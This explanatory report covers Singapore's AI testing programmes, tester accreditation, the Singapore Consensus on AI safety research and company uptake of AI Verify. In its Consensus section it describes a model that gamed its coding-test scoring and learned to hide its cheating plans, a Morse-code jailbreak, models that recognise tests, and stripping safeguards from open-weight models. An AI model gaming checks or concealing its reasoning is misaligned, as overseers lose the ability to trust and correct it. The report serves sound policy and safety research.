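In the third step, testers look at which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, which decisions it made and whether it kept to its permissions. They also check whether the safeguards work. In the gym case, a good safeguard would have kept the agent from changing anyone else's booking, even if it tried.

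This approach needs detailed logs, which many applications lack. In four of the pilot's 17 cases, testers complained that they could not trace what happened inside the application. A company that wants to follow the new kit may have to rebuild part of its agent first.

More than 20 deployers and testers commented on the kit, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Singtel, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute also contributed. The pilot offered little experience with agents to draw on, since only three of its applications used a language model to direct an agent's work.

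### Accrediting the testers

Several pilot participants wanted someone to vouch for testing firms. The Foundation agreed that buyers had a problem because no clear definition of a qualified AI tester existed, according to EDB (2026), the government's investment promotion agency. Josephine Teo announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026. It opened on 14 October, and the Foundation accredited AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

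Before the launch, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* listed five things that it would assess:

- **Technical competence:** whether the firm can perform the particular tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as the starter kit.
- **Good standing:** a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore.
- **Finances:** whether the firm can stay in business.
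- **Operations:** whether it has the staff and systems to take on work.
- **Business scope:** whether it can do what it advertises.

Firms pay nothing to apply or to be accredited. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm has to apply again and meet any new requirements. The Foundation may introduce accredited firms to potential customers.

Accreditation applies to the tester, and only for specific kinds of testing. Ng said it does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, so a company with an AI agent should check that the firm's accreditation covers agents. The Foundation states that accreditation is "not a guarantee or certification that AI systems are completely safe". It warns that a test covers a defined set of risks at one moment. Testing does not cover risks that emerge later, differences in how a customer uses the system, or problems that arise when the system connects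 to other companies' software. The buyer is still responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

These warnings are sensible, but they narrow what accreditation means. If a chatbot's maker replaces its language model the week after an accredited firm tests the chatbot, the results may no longer apply, and the programme does not require the maker to retest it.

### How independent the accreditation is

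IMDA's job includes growing the digital economy, and its subsidiary now decides which testing firms are good enough. These roles can conflict, because an agency that wants a larger testing industry has a reason to keep weak firms in the market that a strict accreditor would reject. The requirement to do business in Singapore has more to do with growing the testing industry than with competence, since a firm in London could test a chatbot well without clients in Singapore.

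The Foundation also knew the first five firms well, because all of them had been testers in the pilot, where they worked on nine of the 17 applications. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that Miguel Fernandes of Resaro was among those who called for formal accreditation. His firm was then in the first group to receive it. The Foundation's *Launch of the AI Tester Accreditation Programme* thanks industry partners for helping to shape the programme, but does not name them in its opening lines.

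Some pilot participants are also members of the Foundation, including the British tester Advai, whose statement appears in AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, and Unique, which joined in October 2024. It is less clear whether Resaro is a member, but *Resaro’s Bias Audit* describes its work for a Singapore government agency on a tool that helps teachers write testimonials for students.

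None of this shows that the Foundation favoured anyone. Few firms sell AI application testing, and those that had spent months testing real applications in the pilot were obvious candidates for the first group. The programme would probably also have been worse if testers hadn't helped design it. Still, a customer can't tell from the outcome whether the five firms passed a demanding assessment or an easy one.

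The Foundation calls its accreditation process independent, and the programme has some safeguards. Firms pay no fees, so the Foundation earns nothing directly by approving them. At each annual renewal, it can drop a firm that no longer meets its standards. The published criteria also cover finances and operations, which makes it harder for a firm to qualify on reputation alone. But none of the five criteria covers conflicts of interest, either for the Foundation or for a tester that sells other services to the company whose product it tests. Neither IMDA nor the Foundation seems to have responded publicly to concerns about IMDA's double role.

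The Singapore Accreditation Council holds ISO certifiers to an international standard that bars them from advising clients on the management systems they certify, whereas the Foundation's main yardstick is a guide written by its own parent agency. State ownership is not the main difference between the two arrangements, because a state agency that promotes business also manages the Council.

The Foundation could check the testers directly by planting faults in an application, giving it to all five firms, and comparing what they found. Laboratories in other fields already run such exercises. Participants in the pilot asked for something similar when they said two testers should reach the same result on the same system. The pilot could not establish whether they would. Changi Airport's chatbot had two testers, but PRISM Eval attacked it with hostile prompts while Guardrails AI simulated ordinary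 passengers, so their results were not comparable.

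## The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, 2025 and 2026

Nobody yet has a reliable way to test AI for some of its gravest risks. In April 2025 and again in May 2026, Singapore's government brought scientists together to agree on which safety problems most need research. The resulting reports, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), cover general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots and agents. They show that Chinese and Western researchers can agree on a list of problems worth studying, but there is much less evidence that anyone has changed what they fund or share because of it.

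### How the 2025 report was made

IMDA organised the first meeting, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, on 26 April 2025 with support from its parent ministry, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. The timing was convenient because a large machine-learning conference had just brought some 8,500 people to Singapore. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), Teo asked the participants for a roadmap for safety research and said that important findings often fail to reach policymakers.

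A planning committee of eight academics had prepared a draft. They were Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Canadian institute Mila, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of MIT, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong of NTU in Singapore. They worked mostly from existing documents, including the International AI Safety Report (a scientific review that Bengio chairs) and research agendas from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Safety Institute and NIST.

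The committee sent the draft to all participants, more than 100 people from 11 countries. They commented in writing and in person, and the drafters revised the text over several rounds. Two of the five writing coordinators were IMDA officials.

The report came out on 8 May, three months after the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration at an AI summit in Paris. In *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025), Tegmark said that Paris had left a false impression that people disagree about AI safety. But the Paris hosts wanted governments to sign a political statement, while IMDA wanted researchers to say what needs studying. Governments could accept the research list and still disagree about everything in the Paris declaration.

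### What the contributors agreed to

"Consensus" here means broad agreement as the drafters judged it. The 2025 report describes no vote, no minimum level of support for a topic and no way of recording dissent. By contrast, national standards bodies vote on ISO standards. The contributors took part as individuals, so listing two OpenAI researchers does not commit OpenAI to anything.

This procedure suits a list of topics better than a ranking. Adding a topic takes nothing away from the other contributors, whereas ranking one topic above another tells some of them that their field matters less. The 2026 report acknowledges that not all contributors agreed on how to prioritise the research. Their agreement is mainly about which topics belong on the list, even though the title refers to "priorities".

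The contributors did not have to agree about the risks either. The 2025 report includes research on "loss of control", in which AI systems escape human control and people have no clear way to regain it. It also notes that experts disagree widely about how likely this is within several years, and that some consider it implausible. A sceptic could still support the research as a way of settling how likely loss of control is.

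### Three areas, and two of the problems in them

The 2025 report divides AI safety research by stages in the life of an AI system. **Risk assessment** means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. **Development** means building systems that behave as intended. **Control** means monitoring AI systems and intervening once they are in use.

One problem in risk assessment is measuring whether a model would help someone do harm. Researchers can run an "uplift study", which compares people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without.

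Suppose 100 novices try a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Of the 50 who can use the model, 14 succeed, compared with 10 of the 50 who can't. The measured uplift is 8 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −9 to +25 points. The model might be useless to an attacker or might more than double the success rate.

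A larger study would narrow the range, but it would still cover only the prompts its participants tried. The 2025 report mentions a model that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after the model's release. The report concludes that current tests can't rule out a given dangerous capability. It therefore recommends work on more precise measurement, ways to draw out hidden capabilities, and thresholds at which a developer should act. AI Verify leaves such thresholds to each company, while the Consensus treats them as an open scientific problem on which competitors could usefully work together.

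One basic difficulty in developing an AI system is telling it what its makers want. The 2025 report describes a developer that scored a system on programming tasks. The system found weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and passed the tests without solving the problems. The developer then trained it to avoid such plans. The training penalised only the plans the developer could see, so the system learned to hide them and kept cheating, which left the developer with no warning.

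One proposed remedy is the "assistance game", in which the system treats its user's goal as uncertain and tries to learn it. For example, if a call centre manager tells an AI agent to reduce waiting times, an agent that optimises only for that number could hang up on callers. An agent that is uncertain about the manager's goal has a reason to ask first. Learning the goal is difficult because people's preferences change and often contradict each other.

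### Do rivals share an interest in safety research?

The contributors also argue that rival companies and countries should share safety work that gives them little advantage over each other, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. They reason that a serious accident anywhere would harm everyone. The 2025 report calls the topics suited to this cooperation "areas of mutual interest" and gives three examples: some kinds of verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

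Safety research can also make AI more powerful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This training makes a model better behaved and also better at its tasks. A government that shared such an advance would help its rival build a stronger product.

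They examine four areas in which rivals might cooperate.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong | How hard for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Less hard |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country steers the rules to suit its own companies | Less hard |
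| Infrastructure | Shared software for running tests | A partner hides a back door in it or uses it to build stronger models | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons | The tests reveal national-security secrets | Harder |

Verification is relatively low-risk because it usually confirms an existing claim and doesn't teach anyone how to improve a model. Even in riskier areas, the danger depends on the project. The paper names Singapore's Project Moonshot, for example, as shared infrastructure that probably exposes nothing sensitive.

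Both editions of the Consensus cite work by Bucknall, apparently this paper, in support of their three examples. The paper supports verification and standards well, but it gives weaker support for evaluations, which it places among the harder areas. This slip is surprising because Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped write both the Consensus and the paper.

A caveat in the 2025 report partly addresses the problem. It distinguishes a warning that a new system could help criminals, which a country would want others to have, from a method for drawing out more dangerous capabilities, which could be sensitive to share. The corresponding passage of the 2026 report omits the caveat. Elsewhere, the 2026 report states that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often benefits every party "at little to no competitive cost".

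That is hard to reconcile with the same report's discussion of AI agents. It describes doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to using agents, and describes progress in both areas as helping innovation as well as safety. If so, a company that makes its agents reliable first can expect to win customers, and would lose a lot by publishing its method. An army would also value an agent that follows instructions.

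The argument is stronger for other items on the list. Developers can share data on what went wrong in an accident without giving competitors the model. They could also share filters that remove child sexual abuse material from training data, since none of them benefits from having it there. Sharing filters for information on biological weapons is riskier, because a detailed filter reveals which passages are dangerous.

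Publishing a list of research topics carries hardly any of these risks. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, it is "coordination", in which parties state a common view and then work separately, rather than "collaboration" on a joint project. American and Chinese scientists were also working together long before the Singapore meetings. China has been the leading source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017.

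### What changed in 2026

The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives the venue as a hotel on the resort island of Sentosa. Teo announced the accreditation programme for AI testers in her opening speech at the meeting. The 2026 report followed in July, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus added a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and accidents had grown despite efforts to prevent them. The 2025 edition had covered resilience in a short subsection of the control area. Resilience research looks for ways to limit the damage when prevention fails, such as screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA or fixing newly discovered software flaws faster.

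Misuse is also the first of three new priorities. According to the report, new AI models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. These discoveries help defenders if they repair the flaws quickly, but otherwise help attackers. The report also cites an estimate that photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse increased by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025.

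Another new priority is the safety of **open-weight models**, which anyone can download and alter. The drafters estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company that runs a closed model can block dangerous requests and ban users, but someone who has downloaded a model can remove its safeguards with a little extra training. According to the 2025 report, dozens of training steps were often enough. The best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge can withstand up to several hundred steps, according to the 2026 edition. The two figures may not cover the same methods, and several hundred steps is still a small job for anyone with suitable hardware.

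Removing dangerous material before training seems to work better than adding safeguards afterwards. In one experiment the report cites, filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as post-training safeguards did. But developers have to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of building a model, and they find out only afterwards whether they chose well.

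The last of the three is about models that **recognise when someone is testing them**. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, found that a version of Anthropic's Claude often remarked that it might be in a test, so the firm could not treat the results as reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. The report suggests removing clues from the tests, watching for suspicious behaviour during them, and designing controls that a model would find hard to evade.

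This last problem also affects Singapore's own testing programmes. A firm that tests a chatbot with a few hundred prompts assumes it will behave the same way with real customers. That assumption is probably safe for a simple helpdesk, but less so for an agent built on one of the most capable models.

The 2026 edition also sorts the priorities into seven policy areas for people who fund research or write standards. In one area, child safety and image-based abuse, the drafters judge that the science is fairly mature and that the main obstacle is getting companies to use it. They also conclude that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to reduce them, but that market incentives were too weak to make companies act.

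This is awkward for Singapore, whose AI Verify framework, starter kits and testing programmes are all voluntary. The report calls for "robust policies" to accompany the research but doesn't say which ones, because policy research is outside its scope. The Decoder noted that the 2025 edition also deliberately left out political questions. The omission probably makes it easier for people from rival countries to contribute, but it also means the Consensus offers little on what its authors now describe as a main obstacle.

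### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report to the 2026 edition sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. The last column of the table applies them to a hypothetical agent that pays a company's suppliers.

| Principle | What it means | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its current task needs | It can pay approved suppliers but can't add new ones |
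| Traceable identity | Others can verify which agent acted, and for whom | The bank sees the agent's own credentials, not a manager's password |
| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what the agent did | It can't alter the log of its payments |
| Validated deployment | The company tests the agent and releases it gradually | It starts with small invoices |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks | It ignores instructions hidden in an invoice |
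| Multi-agent stability | Errors do not spread from agent to agent | A wrong price from an ordering agent doesn't set off hundreds of payments |
| Runtime assurance | The company detects and contains odd behaviour as it happens | An unusual pattern of payments suspends the agent |
| Interruptibility | People can stop the agent and undo its actions | Staff have an off switch that the agent can't disable |
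| Legibility | People can follow the agent's reasoning | It shows the contract behind each payment |
| Human oversight | A person decides when the stakes are high | A manager approves large transfers |

For each principle, the drafters collect guidance from Singapore, China, the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, and examples from AI developers. The result is a kind of crosswalk, and one of its stated aims is to support mutual recognition.

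The report also has the usual weakness of crosswalks, which is that two governments can agree on a principle and still disagree about whether a particular system is safe. For example, the report finds that least privilege is one of the clearest areas of agreement. But China's industry ministry recommends that companies never give agents administrator privileges, whereas the American work that the report cites suggests levels of trust that vary with the setting. A company that gave a trusted agent administrator privileges could be following the American approach and going against the Chinese recommendation.

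Much of the evidence comes from developers' own documents, which show a company's intentions better than its daily practice. The principles also differ in maturity. Limiting access and keeping logs are long-established practices in computer security, while methods for keeping groups of agents stable are still being researched. At an earlier panel, Teo said she expected such groups to come up at the meeting (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*).

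The companion report covers agents that malfunction or are attacked or misused. It leaves out agents that work exactly as built but pursue the wrong goal, the case that most worries many of the main report's contributors. IMDA's starter kit for testing agents, released that October, covers some of the same practical topics, including permissions and logs.

### Who contributed, and who did not

The lists of contributors changed in ways that matter for the argument about rivals.

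| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 8, of whom 2 work at Chinese institutions | 14, of whom 5 work at Chinese institutions |
| Chinese universities and research bodies | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan, Zhejiang and others |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
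| Leading Western developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Foreign government AI institutes and offices | Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, EU | Britain, Japan, South Korea, EU |
| US public bodies | New York City's technology office | None |

The most important change in 2026 is the addition of contributors from Chinese companies. The Chinese contributors in 2025 could contribute research expertise but had no products to make safer. The 2026 list also includes two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry, and one from India's IT ministry.

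No US federal agency appears in either list. Davies wrote that "leaders from 11 countries", including the United States, attended the first meeting, but apart from the one city official, the American contributors came from companies, universities and non-profits. Federal staff may have attended without contributing. Both editions cite NIST documents among their sources, and Elham Tabassi, who led the work on the AI RMF at NIST, contributed to the 2026 edition while at the Brookings Institution, a think tank. The reports therefore draw on official American thinking, but they don't establish that the US government shares the view that rivals should cooperate.

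Some contributors also have a commercial interest in the recommendations because their firms sell AI testing. The 2026 report has a new paragraph on independent testing firms, which it says can check developers' claims and help buyers choose products. Its contributors included employees of AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering and Vulcan, all of which the AI Verify Foundation accredited as testers five months after the meeting. Resaro, another of the first five accredited testers, had contributed in 2025. The advice is reasonable, and there is no sign of who wrote it.

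### What has happened because of it

Supporters value the Consensus partly because it happened at all. Xue Lan told Davies that it was a promising sign of global cooperation at a time of geopolitical division. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an OECD article by IMDA staff, presents it as a roadmap that lets governments and developers build on international best practice. Bucknall and colleagues summarise the view of sceptics, who think that working with a rival on AI can endanger national security. A longer list of Chinese contributors would not reassure these sceptics. The reports respond to them with the aviation comparison, which is only partly convincing because Boeing and Airbus are not potential military enemies.

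The Consensus has an effect in the stronger sense only if it leads someone to make a different decision, such as funding a project they would otherwise have turned down. The most direct evidence is one sentence in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), in which Teo said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for research projects that the Consensus had prioritised. She did not name the funders, projects or amounts, and the offers may not become grants. She also said that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and a local non-profit to connect the meeting with the UN's dialogue on AI governance. This gives the Consensus a larger audience but does not show that it has changed anyone's decision.

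Citations are even weaker evidence. The companion report cites the 2025 edition, but both come from Singapore's project. It also cites a June 2026 announcement by Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and others about investing in safety research on groups of agents. The announcement came a month after the meeting, which suggests a link, but the funders could have had the same idea independently. The citation shows only that the report's drafters knew of the programme.

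The Consensus's influence is especially hard to detect because the committee took many of the topics in its first draft from the research agendas of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British institute. When one of these organisations now funds a topic on the list, it may be following the plan it already had.

Singapore's diplomacy raises the same difficulty. In September 2026, its foreign minister proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). A month later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting serious AI incidents, so that countries and companies could learn from each other's failures (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). A connection is quite likely, since shared incident reporting is a priority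 in the 2026 report and the same government convened the meeting. However, the idea is older than either edition, as Bucknall and colleagues discussed common standards for incidents in April 2025.

Wong's pilot would at least be a practical test of the argument about mutual interest. A developer that reports a serious failure gives its competitors useful information and risks embarrassment at home, and it benefits only if they report their failures too.

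## Which companies have used AI Verify, and what they used it for

The AI Verify Foundation has published accounts of five companies' experience with AI Verify. One company, the recruitment software firm X0PA, says it kept using the toolkit after its first trial. The other accounts mostly describe trials of early versions. The number of users is unknown because anyone can download and run the software without telling IMDA.

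### More than 120 members

The Foundation started in June 2023 with seven premier members and more than 50 general members. A year later it had more than 120 members, and Amazon Web Services and Dell had joined the premier group, TechNode Global reported. The Foundation does not seem to have announced a newer total.

The AI Verify Foundation currently lists nine premier members: Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. Aicadium is no longer on the list, and Resaro has joined it. Resaro's membership is relevant to how independent the tester accreditation is, because the Foundation has accredited Resaro as a tester and premier members help set the Foundation's direction.

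Membership is the first of the five levels of uptake, and it is weak evidence of the others. In statements collected by the AI Verify Foundation, one member expects that the tools "will significantly aid" companies that want to show their AI is well designed. Another is building its own product for diagnosing AI models and sees the Foundation as a place to collaborate and learn. Neither of these reasons for joining involves running a test. The Foundation also counted more than 250 people at its April 2026 conference on standards, but attendance does not show that someone has tested an AI system.

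### What the companies tested

In May 2025, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* listed seven stories. One covers Resaro's contributions to the open-source code, and another covers its test of a search assistant for Singapore Airlines. The remaining five are about Dell, IBM, Singapore Airlines, STRIDES Digital and X0PA. In its testimonial on the foundation's *AI Verify Toolkit* page, Dell praises the toolkit as a "unified framework" but doesn't name a system. The other four companies describe what they tested.

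| Company | System | Version of AI Verify | Level of uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Airlines | Chatbot for staff questions about human resources | Beta, before the May 2022 pilot | Trial |
| X0PA | Model that predicts which job candidates will be shortlisted | Alpha in 2022, then later use | Routine use, by its own account |
| IBM | Credit-risk model | Pilot | Trial |
| STRIDES Digital | Model that predicts whether electric-vehicle chargers are occupied | Pilot, in June 2023 | Trial |

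IBM had some criticism of AI Verify after its trial. According to AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify*, the company thought the tests of robustness, explainability and fairness could all benefit from outside contributions. It also said it would support the framework in its own AI governance platform. This support could bring AI Verify to IBM's customers without any of them installing the toolkit, but the account covers only IBM's intention to provide it.

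STRIDES Digital, part of the Singapore transport company SMRT, worked with a business partner to try AI Verify on a model that estimates how busy a charging point will be. The AI Verify Foundation reports that the company found the framework a useful guide to its system's objectives and risks. When the model is wrong, a driver usually loses some time, so the company's good experience is weak evidence that AI Verify would catch a serious problem in a hospital's or bank's AI system.

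These companies are not a random sample. Singapore Airlines and X0PA advised IMDA while it was developing AI Verify, and IBM and Dell are premier members of the AI Verify Foundation, which published their stories. A company that tried the toolkit and gave up would have had little reason to volunteer an account.

### Singapore Airlines and its chatbot

AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success* gives the fullest description of a trial, which involved Singapore Airlines' chatbot, Joey. The airline developed Joey itself and launched it in April 2021 so that employees anywhere in the world could get answers to human resources (HR) questions without waiting for HR staff. A language model searches the airline's HR documents and its answers to common questions, then ranks those that seem relevant.

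The airline's staff spent considerable time preparing. They had to learn how AI Verify organised its principles, decide what those principles meant for the tests and process checks, set up a suitable computing environment and document all their findings.

They then ran into a bigger problem, which was that the software could not test a model that ranks documents, as Joey's does.

A useful test would have measured how often Joey found the right document. HR staff could have written 100 questions about rules in Singapore and 100 about rules elsewhere, and noted which document answered each one. If Joey had put the right document among its top three results for 92 of the Singapore questions but only 71 of the others, the airline would have known that employees abroad were getting worse answers, and roughly how much worse. A process check cannot reveal this, because the airline's written procedures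 for building Joey would look the same whether the second score was 71 or 95.

Singapore Airlines went ahead with the process checks where it could, and made three changes afterwards:

- It introduced tests of the relevant principles at different stages of developing an AI system.
- It improved its model card, a short document that describes what a model is for and how it works, and added a visual aid showing how well the model could be explained.
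- It continued to teach staff about responsible AI.

All three concern how the airline manages AI. The story gives no accuracy figure for Joey and mentions no correction to its answers, which is roughly what one would expect from a trial that used only the management half of AI Verify. The result still matters because a change to the development process affects every system the airline builds later, whereas a fix to Joey would have improved only that system.

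For its later search assistant, which used generative AI, the airline used an outside tester, Resaro, working with IMDA. The airline was still interested in testing, but this isn't evidence that it ran the AI Verify toolkit again.

### X0PA's continued use, and its "certification"

The evidence of routine use is strongest for X0PA. Its model predicts which job applicants will be shortlisted, so an unfair model could keep people from getting work. AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring* reports that the company spent about two weeks learning the toolkit's input requirements and outputs. It then built a data pipeline that converts its records into AI Verify's input format, so it can check for bias at any time. Few companies would build such a pipeline for a single trial. X0PA says the fairness metrics also helped it choose which information about candidates the model should use.

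The story omits how often X0PA runs the checks, which metrics it uses and how large the gaps are. The choice of metric would matter a great deal. If past recruiters unfairly passed over older women, a model that learned to reproduce their shortlists perfectly would make no errors when measured against those shortlists. Comparing error rates between groups would then show no gap, even though the model was repeating the recruiters' bias. To detect this bias, X0PA would have to compare how often each group was shortlisted, or find a better measure of who deserved to be.

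The evidence is also getting old. According to the story, X0PA "continues to use AI Verify even today", but the story was online by April 2024, when a journal accepted *Verifying AI* (Lim and Chng, 2024), which discusses the Foundation's first three user accounts. X0PA also did not write the story itself. X0PA AI calls it the case study that the Foundation "wrote about us".

X0PA AI markets its product as "AI VERIFY certified" and as the only recruitment platform with this certification. But the AI Verify toolkit produces a report and has no pass mark that a certificate could confirm. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* states that AI Verify neither sets ethical standards nor guarantees that a tested system is free from bias. A buyer who took "certified" literally would think that someone outside X0PA had judged the model against a standard.

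X0PA's advertisement suggests that the company expects buyers to care about AI Verify. But it expects them to value a certificate, which AI Verify does not offer.

### What the code repositories show

The Foundation keeps its software on GitHub, a website where developers share code and record changes to it. Users can "star" a project to bookmark it, or "fork" it to make a copy they can alter.

The toolkit attracted modest interest in its first two years. Lim and Chng counted 14 active contributors in early 2024, found that they made changes infrequently, and judged the project less visible than comparable libraries. By about April 2025 it had 143 stars and 38 forks, according to *mock-aiverify-apigw*, Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for one of the toolkit's components.

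Project Moonshot, the testing program for language models, has done better. In early February 2026, Ecosyste.ms recorded 308 stars, 59 forks and 1,159 changes by 35 contributors. The most active contributor made about 17% of the changes, so the project does not depend on one person. Developers had updated the code that week. After more than two years of work, it was still at version 0.7.6, which the Foundation described as a beta. These figures probably understate the activity, because IMDA also offers a version of Moonshot for automated testing from a separate repository.

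The GitHub numbers are better evidence of developer activity than of company use. They don't show how many of Moonshot's 35 contributors work for IMDA or its suppliers, and outside contributors may never have tested a product with it. A bank, meanwhile, could download the toolkit once, run it every week on its own computers and leave no trace on GitHub. This privacy is deliberate, but it leaves IMDA without an easy way to count users.

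A survey would be a better measure if it asked companies which version they ran in the past year, how many systems they tested with it, and who read the reports. The last question matters most to Singapore's argument that compatible frameworks save companies money.

### Does anyone rely on the reports?

None of the stories about Singapore Airlines, X0PA, IBM and STRIDES Digital mentions a customer, auditor or insurer that made a decision because of an AI Verify report. X0PA says its clients need to be able to trust its system, but it does not say that any of them asked to see the results.

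This may partly reflect what the Foundation asks. Its questionnaire for companies that want to share their experience has six groups of questions, covering the company, the system and version tested, the reasons for using AI Verify, the difficulties, the lessons, and the company's views on trustworthy AI. The last group includes "Would you recommend AI Verify?" The Foundation doesn't ask whether anyone outside the company requested the report or accepted it instead of making their own checks. Companies could volunteer this information, but one extra question would produce much better evidence.

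The stories don't help in judging the crosswalks either, because all four companies had begun their trials before the first crosswalk came out in October 2023. The AI Verify Foundation said at the time that the crosswalk would help reduce the cost of meeting several sets of requirements. It invited companies to use AI Verify for the outcomes it shares with the NIST framework and report back.

If buyers do rely on AI Verify, the evidence would mostly be in supplier questionnaires, contracts and insurance applications, which companies rarely publish. A bank could have asked every supplier for a report since 2023 without outsiders knowing. Suppliers have no duty to publish their reports, and a thorough report would list weaknesses that a competitor could use.

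Confidentiality can't fully explain why none of the published stories mentions a supplier winning a contract with the help of an AI Verify report. Both the supplier and the Foundation would have good reason to publicize such a win, so if these wins were common, at least one story would probably include one. Their absence is a reason to doubt that reliance on the reports is common, but there are few stories, mostly about early trials, so it isn't enough to conclude that reliance never happens.

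### Why so little use is visible

The simplest explanation is that AI Verify is voluntary, so companies can ignore it or keep their results private.

The time AI Verify takes probably puts off some small firms. X0PA needed two weeks just to understand the toolkit, even though it had a suitable model and engineers who could build the pipeline. But cost can't be the main obstacle for everyone, because companies in Singapore pay for ISO certificates when they think customers want them. A purchasing manager with 20 suppliers to assess will usually prefer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which gives an outside firm's verdict, to an AI Verify report, which contains a lot of evidence that the manager has to interpret without a pass mark.

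Lim and Chng add explanations related to the product. The toolkit supported too few kinds of model, as Singapore Airlines had discovered. Its documentation was meant for developers, governance specialists and risk managers all at once. The published stories also lacked the detail another company would need to do the same, such as how a user had connected the toolkit to its own systems. Gerry Chng works in Deloitte's cyber risk practice in Singapore, so he has some idea of what corporate risk managers look for.

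Data scientists who only wanted fairness metrics could already get them free from IBM's AI Fairness 360 or Microsoft's Fairlearn. Lim and Chng thought that AI Verify's advantage was in packaging such tests for risk managers, who found the existing libraries hard to use. If they are right, the toolkit's natural customers seldom installed software from GitHub, and the Foundation had to reach them some other way.

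The timing was also unlucky, because IMDA released the toolkit's code just as many companies were turning to chatbots, almost a year before Moonshot could test them. According to an opinion article carried by Singapore Law Watch, Foundation members including DataRobot, Resaro and Singtel had validated Moonshot's usefulness. DataRobot and Singtel had also helped develop it, so their approval is weaker evidence than an outside company's would be.

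### The argument that methods matter more than reports

IMDA's officials tend to describe a wider aim than getting companies to produce reports. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Denise Wong, an assistant chief executive at IMDA, argued in 2026 that deployers, testers, researchers and policymakers must work together to turn what they learn from testing into practical standards. On this view, AI Verify succeeds when a company learns a good method from it and applies that method with its own software, even though the company will not be counted as a user.

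The AI Verify Foundation says participants in its assurance sandbox do not have to use its tools, although it would like to know why if they choose others. The sandbox cases in its *Case Study Compendium*, such as Resaro's test of a legal search tool for the Singapore Academy of Law, therefore show that participants were interested in testing, but not necessarily that they used AI Verify or Moonshot.

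Singapore Airlines' experience gives this argument some support. The airline could not run any of the technical tests, but it still changed how it develops AI, which a count of completed technical tests would not show.

AI Verify is useful as a shared method only if a third party can compare different companies' results. But it lets each company choose the data, groups and metric, so two recruitment firms could both follow it faithfully and produce figures that a buyer couldn't compare. The Foundation plans to work with MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, to develop a common safety benchmark for language models. This is more promising because it would apply the same tests to every model.

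The number of reports also matters for IMDA's original plan to work out acceptable results for each industry. To judge whether a five-point gap between age groups is good or bad for a lender, IMDA would need to know what gaps other lenders have found. It can't learn that from a few success stories without figures, or from reports that companies keep private, however many there are. IMDA could ask companies to submit their results anonymously, with the metric and the type of system but no model or customer data. That would preserve most of the privacy that attracted companies to self-testing and give IMDA data for setting thresholds.

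## Whether governments and standards bodies have adopted Singapore's work

The closest Singapore has come to shaping an official text abroad is at ISO and IEC, where the proposal for a project on testing generative AI cites Project Moonshot. Evidence of its influence elsewhere is weaker. AI Verify is still voluntary in Singapore, and in 2026 the country's ministers began calling for international rules that go well beyond it.

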